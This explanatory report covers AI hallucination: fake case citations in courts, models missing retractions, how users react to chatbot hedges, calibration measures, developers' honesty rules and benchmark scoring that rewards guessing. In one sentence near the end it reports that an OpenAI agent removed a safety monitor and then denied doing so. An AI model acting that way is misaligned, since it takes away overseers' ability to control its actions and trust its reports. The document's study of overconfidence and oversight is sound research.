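In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued over 2,000 decisions involving cases made up by AI, mostly in filings by people representing themselves.

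That figure comes from a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total as 2,334 by late November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

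The database covers the United States best because court records there are easier to obtain. It also misses fabrications that nobody noticed or that no decision mentioned. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 UK cases by late October, including suspected ones.

People can pick up AI errors from a search engine without opening a chatbot. A *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) described an English prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

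Courts have an advantage over journals in catching fakes because the opposing side gains by exposing them. But exposure doesn't guarantee a proper correction. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the opposing brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI and the next day filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly.

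A search for invented case names would miss that second version because the cases are real. Charlotin's database counts inventions but not copies of them, so it can't show how often a false claim in one filing reappears in another.

### Do models know which papers journals have retracted?

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly said in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases that the article had not been retracted. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it.

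The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling an unretracted article retracted. In a test on 34,070 unretracted articles, they made 55 such claims when they had the full text and 28 when they had only the title and abstract. A model's statement that an article is sound is very weak evidence that it is, since the model would probably say the same about a retracted one.

This test measures what models know when asked directly, but not how often they use retracted findings in ordinary answers. A chatbot that checks online could do much better. The closest evidence on corrected news claims comes from Full Fact's second round of questions. After the charity published its findings, chatbots dropped some errors but repeated others.

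### Are later models learning from earlier models' mistakes?

Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which future models learn today's invented references from papers in their training data. They have evidence for an earlier part of the loop, since in all four archives a growing share of references led to Google Scholar entries that had citations but no publication behind them. They did not test whether a model had learned any of these references.

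Tay doubts that invented references spread much through model training, because he thinks any one of them is too rare in the training data to have much influence. He knows of no study that has tested this. A study could test whether models produce well-known phantom references more often than their frequency in the literature would predict. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that a rare error can persist in models, but an unusual phrase may be easier to learn than one reference among millions.

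The evidence is clearer that models' inventions are reaching places where later systems might find them. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) searched ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, for names that models habitually invent, such as Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and Aris Thorne. The researchers discarded any that matched a traceable person and were left with 436 publication records. They also found some on Semantic Scholar, a database that many AI research tools search. These records show that the material is available to later models, but not that any model has used it.

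### What a developer can fix

The most reliable way to prevent invented references is to stop the model from writing authors and titles itself. Tay describes a system in which a database gives each passage a code, and the model puts only the code in its answer. An ordinary program then checks that the code is real and replaces it with the full reference.

This works best with a fixed collection of documents, such as a database of journal articles, and is hard to apply to the open web. It also doesn't ensure that the document supports the claim, so it would not have prevented the false descriptions in *Leiske v. Kidd*. Zhao and colleagues think that real references attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented ones, and harder to detect.

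Developers could also compare answers from several models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same reference. This check should remove most references invented by only one model. But it could fail in a case like Williamson's phantom article, because several models that search the web may find the same false entry and cite it.

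Errors are hard to filter out of training data. Information for Practice's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* points out that deleting every document that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense. It adds that many developers, including OpenAI, don't disclose exactly what they train on, so outsiders can't easily look for similar errors. Retraining alone won't help if the new data contain the same mistakes.

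A developer can make a model check whether an article has been retracted before using it. This works only if someone has retracted the article, and most papers with invented references have received no correction. A developer also can't update copies of a model that people already run on their own computers, and the three models that Thelwall tested can all be freely downloaded.

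## How a chatbot's expressions of doubt change what users believe

A chatbot can mark a doubtful claim with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but I think the bridge opened in 1911". This gives users a reason to check the claim before they copy it into an article or a court filing. A hedge applies to a particular claim, unlike a standing disclaimer such as ChatGPT's, which had no detectable effect on how much people relied on a misleading article. But hedges help only if they appear on answers that are likely to be wrong and if users understand them as intended.

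### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answers are right. Someone who is 80% confident in each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 80 of them are right. To measure it, researchers sort answers into groups (called bins) with similar confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

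ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

An ECE of 0 is perfect. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that someone can tell which answers are wrong. This second ability is discrimination, and its usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

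AUC = P(more confidence in the right answer) + ½ × P(equal confidence)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this invented example, three people judge the same ten chatbot answers, six of which are right. Each confidence level is its own bin.

| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% in all six | 60% in all four | 0 | 0.50 |
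| Ben | 95% in all six | 85% in all four | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Cleo | 90% in four, 50% in two | 90% in one, 50% in three | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Cleo was 90% confident in five answers, of which 80% were right, and 50% confident in another five, of which 40% were right. Her confidence was 10 points too high in both groups, so her ECE is 0.10. There are 24 ways to pair one of her right answers with a wrong one. She was more confident in the right answer in 12 of these pairs and equally confident in both answers in 10. Ties count as half, so her AUC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71.

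Ana is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Ben trusts the wrong answers far too much, yet he could find every error by checking the four answers he is least sure of. A chatbot that put the same hedge on every answer might make its users better calibrated, but like Ana, they wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

### The gap between a model's confidence and its users'

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can see how much probability it gives to each option in a multiple-choice question. Users normally see only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how much of this information reaches users. In the first experiment, 122 Americans read questions with answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance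 that each answer was right.

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78), but users' estimates barely did (0.59 to 0.60). Users were also less calibrated than the models, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too confident in the models' answers. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Users would probably overestimate a more accurate chatbot by less.

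A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how much confidence the explanations expressed ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and how long they were (long, short, or only the answer and the expression of confidence). People's confidence in the answers rose with each step in expressed certainty and each step in length. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The results were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

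Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a chatbot matched its wording to its internal confidence. They discarded every rating in which the two did not match, such as those where "I am sure" accompanied an answer the model had given a low probability. In the remaining ratings, users were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their calibration generally still fell short of the models'. The participants never used such a chatbot, and because they had seen many mismatched phrases, they may have paid less attention to the wording than people would if it were consistently reliable.

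The matched wording did not improve people's own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could learn from a hedge that the model's answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

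A chatbot's hedges can improve people's answers when people can check its claims. In an early experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, which they could answer using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was right.

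| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, so the study is only weak evidence that "I" makes a hedge more effective. Within each group, the drop in agreement from unhedged to hedged answers was larger for impersonal hedges (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than for first-person ones (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The only clear difference between the two kinds was that people were less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person.

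Random hedges improved users' accuracy overall because the AI was wrong half the time and users could look elsewhere for answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A first-person hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right.

Hedges can keep users from accepting an AI's wrong answers, but they can also turn users away from right ones, so they help less when the AI is more accurate. If the effects stayed the same size, first-person hedges placed at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. These rough figures come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that hedges from today's more accurate chatbots must be more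 likely to appear on wrong answers than on right ones to help users.

### The same phrase in different languages

People are sensitive to small differences in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on how it was introduced:

| Introduction | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
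| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase got only 25 responses. Phrases ranked next to each other could therefore easily swap places in a larger study, but the gap between the highest and lowest phrases is too large to be due to chance.

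Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar task to compare languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and asked half the questions in that language and half in English. For each hard geography question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strongly confident wording on a separate set of exam questions.

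| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly confident replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when strongly confident | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues treat the bottom row as the chance that someone relies on a wrong answer when GPT-4o uses strong wording. This assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one, which is reasonable when they can't see the answer. But the row doesn't account for how often the model uses strong wording in each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, while in English nearly all were moderate or strong. A Japanese user would therefore see fewer strongly worded errors than an English user, and might not accept more errors overall.

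However, the weak wording protected Japanese speakers less than it would have in English. They relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese, including the hedges. Linguists have found that "I think" and "maybe" are ordinary parts of Japanese conversation, so listeners may not take them as signs of real doubt.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed in its answers. GPT-5 mini had written the answers at four intended levels of certainty, and readers gave the lowest and highest probability each wording suggested to them. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities than others to phrases meant to express the least certainty, while Japanese speakers gave lower ones than others to phrases meant to express high certainty.

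The two studies asked different questions, so their Japanese results do not necessarily conflict. Someone can think an AI sounds unsure and still rely on it. Terranova and colleagues also had only seven to ten readers per language after excluding people whose ratings of clear-cut phrases were far from the expected values. These exclusions removed careless readers, but may also have removed some who honestly read the phrases differently. Even the remaining English readers gave ranges averaging 23 points wide, so hedges do not convey precise probabilities.

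### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

The tone of an explanation can also affect how closely people examine it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. The researchers planted an error in most of the explanations by leaving out a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone, using words like "may" and "seems" in some explanations and words like "likely" or "definitely" in others.

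| Tone | Said the reasoning contained an error | Agreement with the judgement (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A significantly smaller share of people reported an error when the tone was confident than when it was neutral. The hedged tone made little difference, so the result is better evidence against confident wording than for hedging. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone, so a developer who only asked users how much they trusted the system would have missed the effect.

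The percentages for tone appear to include the explanations with no planted error, since people noticed about 58% of the planted errors on average, more than the figure for any of the three tones. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect for explanations with a missing step, so confident wording probably did keep people from noticing some real errors.

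### What happens when hedges are in the right or the wrong place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is the clearest test of where hedges should go. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks it from 24 candidates and places it. The AI can pick the wrong piece when a description such as "the pink spiral piece" fits more than one candidate. The study had 210 people in the UK read these exchanges from the describer's side and say whether they would accept each move or step in, for example by asking the AI to undo it. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

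| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges placed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

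With the original message, people could not tell which moves were wrong. A precise description of the chosen piece lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding perfectly placed hedges lowered acceptance by about another 21 points.

The researchers put these hedges on about half of the wrong moves. On the hedged moves, acceptance fell from 59% to 34%, a statistically significant drop. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. The AI could not have placed the hedges itself, because the researchers used the correct answers to place them.

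To test something a real chatbot could do, Poelitz and colleagues separately asked GPT-4.1 how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They added a hedge when the probabilities were too spread out. Their measure of spread was entropy:

H = −(sum over all pieces of *p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of a piece and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when the model gives all the probability to one piece, 1.10 when it splits the probability equally among three pieces, and 1.39 when it splits the probability equally among four. The threshold was 1.34, so only the four-way split would have triggered a hedge.

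Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have landed on wrong moves nearly as often. The next table compares acceptance of the same moves by people who saw these hedges and people who saw only the descriptions.

| | Descriptions only | Descriptions and self-chosen hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves that got a hedge | 57% | 41% |
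| Wrong moves that got no hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right moves that got a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Right moves that got no hedge | 69% | 72% |

The second row offers very weak evidence of a worrying side effect. People who see hedges on some moves may assume the AI is sure of the others, and so accept more of the errors it misses. Poelitz and colleagues say that none of the differences between these two groups is significant, and they report no separate test of the rise from 56% to 62%. Their p-value for the 16-point drop in the first row was 0.22. If responses to the missed errors varied about as much, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 6 points roughly six times in ten.

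It is still useful to ask how good the hedges would have to be if the rise were real. Suppose hedges catch a share *q* of the errors. Suppose also that people accept 34% of the errors that get a hedge, as they did with perfectly placed hedges, and 62% of the rest. The share of all errors they accept is then

34*q* + 62 × (1 − *q*) = 62 − 28*q*

Without hedges, people accepted 56%. The hedges would therefore leave them better off only if *q* exceeded 6 ÷ 28, or about 0.21, meaning more than a fifth of the errors were caught.

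This illustration combines figures from two groups that may not be comparable. People accepted 41% of the errors that got a self-chosen hedge, not 34%, and using 41% would raise the threshold to about 29%. But in the group with perfectly placed hedges, acceptance of the errors without a hedge fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because the hedges made people more careful in general. If people usually react this way, no threshold applies.

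The formula also leaves out right answers, where the self-chosen hedges seem to have done the most harm. Overall, people who saw these hedges accepted somewhat fewer wrong moves than people who saw only the descriptions (50% against 57%), but far fewer right ones (60% against 79%). The second difference was close to significant (p = 0.09). If poorly placed hedges do harm, they probably do it more by making people reject right answers than by making them accept wrong ones.

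### Do a model's words of doubt match its internal confidence?

A chatbot can hedge in the right places only if it has an internal signal of when it is wrong and its wording reflects that signal. In the puzzle game, the signal was weak even in newer models, with entropy predicting errors at AUCs between 0.55 and 0.66 across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Poelitz and colleagues added similar-looking pieces to the board, the models made many more errors but became hardly any less certain. They tended to choose a wrong look-alike with almost as much certainty as they had chosen the right piece. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty can't flag these errors.

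The models also expressed little of their uncertainty. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7%, and GPT-5.5, the newest, on 6.2%.

Models do somewhat better on factual questions, but they lose information when they put their confidence into words. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) converted models' hedges into numbers, using a program trained on human ratings of how confident such phrases sound. They compared these numbers with other signs of confidence. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

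| Source of the confidence estimate | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary wording | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Its wording when told to hedge if uncertain | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| A percentage the model states on request | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Agreement in meaning between repeated answers | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The model's ordinary wording was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, although its repeated answers contained much more information about which were right. A simple instruction made the wording reflect part of that information. Tao and colleagues also trained a small open model on examples of well-matched hedges, which improved both calibration and discrimination.

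Terranova and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of repeated answers, then hedges such as "probably". Stated percentages were the worst calibrated, though they look more precise than hedges. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages.

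A model's expressions of doubt could still be informative if each phrase, such as "perhaps", always went with the same level of internal confidence, whatever a human would mean by it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. For each phrase, they then averaged this figure over all the sentences in which the model used it.

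Within one set of questions, a model's average confidence when using a phrase predicted its confidence in new sentences with that phrase, with a typical error of 8 to 16 points out of 100. When Liu and Cohan applied the average to a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. Many phrases also had similar averages, so "perhaps" and "probably" might stand for nearly the same confidence. This makes some models look consistent even though their phrases are less useful for distinguishing levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its phrases also differed very little from one another.

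Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, largely because sentences with no hedge reliably ranked first. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users of models like these can learn something from the presence of a hedge but not much from its wording.

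Consistency is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it every time it is asked, and would count as fully confident. Even if its hedging matched this kind of confidence perfectly, users would get no warning of the error.

### Would hedges make answers useless, or teach users to ignore them?

Developers have a commercial reason to worry about hedging. One participant who saw the first-person hedges in the medical experiment called the system "very non-committal" and did not feel they could trust it. But that system hedged half of its answers, chosen at random. A chatbot that hedged less often, and mostly when it was wrong, would probably annoy people less. Users can also still use a hedged answer, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants continued to use the hedged answers that were correct.

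The usefulness of a hedge depends on what the reader can do in response. People who could search the web gave better answers when they saw hedges, but people who had only their own knowledge did not. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions. The participants struggled with the same cases as the AI.

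The objection that users will learn to ignore hedges is harder to answer, because ignoring a badly placed hedge is often sensible. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. It hedges 60% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones, roughly the rates Poelitz and colleagues found when they applied an entropy rule to the three GPT models. Of the 465 hedged answers, 405 (87%) would be right, compared with 93% of the answers without a hedge. A user who checked every hedged answer would have to check 465 answers to find 60 errors.

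If the same chatbot hedged only 5% of its right answers, 60 of its 105 hedged answers would be wrong, so users would have good reason to pay attention to its hedges. For an accurate chatbot, hedging fewer right answers can therefore matter more than hedging a few more wrong ones.

None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether they stop noticing hedges. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of a model's answers depended more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. This suggests that users who get feedback would eventually learn how reliable a chatbot's hedges are. The Japanese speakers who discounted hedges show that people can get used to expressions of doubt, though they presumably did so by talking with each other, not with chatbots.

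Users may also misunderstand what a hedge is about. ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts on headlines made people more likely to believe false ones, possibly because the wording sounded like mild approval. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the search engine had expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 who had seen hedges said it couldn't answer the question well, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or was not allowed to give medical advice. People who explain a hedge in either of these ways have no reason to doubt the particular answer it accompanies.

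## What developers do, and could do, to show that a model can be wrong

How a developer trains a chatbot largely determines whether it hedges on the answers it gets wrong. Some developers have also published rules on honesty and doubt for their models, so we can compare those rules with what the models do.

### The written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That should include admitting a mistake the model has noticed. Two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Model Release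 Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions based on a false premise.

In the Spec, users can explicitly override a "user-level" principle, while a "guideline" is a weaker default that can give way without anyone asking. An earlier version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, made "Do not lie" a user-level rule but "Express uncertainty" only a guideline. That version also ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

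OpenAI wants its model to point out what a user may have overlooked but leave the decision to them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the example of an angry email. The model can mention that the user might regret sending it, but shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published in January. It asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, even when this means disagreeing with official bodies. It treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as dishonest, and asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety.

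Askell and colleagues want Claude to encourage independent thinking, partly because a model that talks with so many people could make their opinions more alike. They accept that people can reasonably rely on a source without checking every statement, as with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is.

The public documents from Google and xAI are less specific. Google's policy guidelines say its Gemini app should avoid false statements that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, but that rule doesn't cover how to express doubt. In May 2025, xAI published Grok's standing instructions for replies on X, which told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Those instructions concern other people's claims, so Grok could follow them and still be far too sure of its own.

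### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI has tested this itself. In Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. But the test dates from March, so it used an earlier Spec. It also covered everything from risky requests to writing style, so a model could score well overall and still be poor at expressing doubt. The experiments on hedges suggest this is a real weakness, since GPT-5 mini's ordinary wording hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

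OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version of its AI rulebook (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before publishing that version, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and promises to report the gaps it finds.

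One reason for the gap may be that the rules are clearest in easy cases, where they are least needed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A chatbot should obviously admit doubt about a photograph it can't open, but it is much harder to say what it should do when five websites agree on where the photograph came from and may all have copied the same rumour.

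### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of hallucination on how developers and researchers score models. They begin with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about a fifth of questions about birthdays wrong after this stage.

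Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. But most of the well-known tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from guessing is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Abstaining scores 0 and wrong answers aren't penalised, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has a reason to train models that always guess, as students do in exams marked this way.

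Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from guessing is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score for three levels of confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
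|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

They want the makers of the main tests to adopt this rule. They argue that a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence while dozens of other tests still rewarded guesses.

OpenAI's summary of the paper shows how much scoring can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its o4-mini model was right on 24% and wrong on 75%, and almost never abstained. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. A model that never answered would score 0 and beat both, so a penalty can also reward a useless model if the questions are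 hard enough.

The rule also can't make a model's confidence accurate. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each answer in a set, but only 70% of them are right. With a threshold of 90%, it will answer every question and lose an average of two points per question. The test exposes the overconfidence, but the developer still has to find a way to reduce it.

Some newer tests penalise errors. The Omniscience Index, for instance, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

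### Expressing doubt instead of refusing

Better scoring may only move models from guessing too much to refusing too much. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, think most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts, and little from their getting better at recognising what they don't know. They suspect models' ability to recognise this is inherently limited. In the studies they reviewed, models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

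In a simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 answered a quarter of questions wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right ones, leaving about 36 right answers per 100 questions instead of 75. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share would fall below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more, and the researchers know of no method that has reached that level on questions like these.

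Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and having the model hedge when it is unsure. Their goal, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for the uncertainty a model expresses to match its internal uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. Suppose a model is 60% sure of each answer in a batch, and 60% of them are right. To avoid errors, it would have to withhold the whole batch, but if it can hedge, it can offer all the answers as possibilities to check.

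OpenAI's old ranking of outcomes shows how this fits with the scoring argument. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a confident right answer, 0.7 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −0.5 for a hedged wrong answer and −2 for a confident wrong one. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a confident answer earns 3*p* − 2 points on average and a hedged one earns 1.2*p* − 0.5. The model scores best by abstaining when *p* is below about 42%, hedging up to about 83%, and answering confidently above that. These scores are invented, but a model has no reason to hedge on any test that gives hedges no credit.

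The proposal seems achievable because a faithful model only has to match its wording to its own confidence, and it already contains everything it needs to do that. Avoiding every error would be harder, since its claims would have to match the outside world. The weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong, and its faithful wording will then sound confident. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them.

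Changing the definition of a hallucination doesn't change what the reader is told. A false claim is still false when it is hedged, and whether the hedge reduces the harm depends on how the reader reacts to it. Experiments on this have had mixed results, particularly for people who can't check the claim.

Researchers who are more optimistic about abstention argue that models may contain a better signal of truth than current methods can extract. If they are right, models could withhold errors while withholding far fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact, and without one a model can't distinguish an error from knowledge in order to report it. They point out that methods for detecting the signal tend to fail on new kinds of question, and that training models to confess has worked for deliberate violations but not for factual errors.

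Attempts to produce faithful hedges have used special prompts, further training on examples, and direct changes to a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes another approach, rewarding models during training. Training on fixed examples has a built-in problem, because the right amount of doubt depends on what the particular model knows. If an example gives "I don't know" as the answer to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to feign doubt. It may also learn a superficial habit, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

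The training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant may also make it overconfident. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence of this. In multilingual tests, however, Terranova and colleagues found that this training made models' internal probabilities less well calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also consistently improved the calibration of the confidence models expressed in words.

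### Disclaimers and labels

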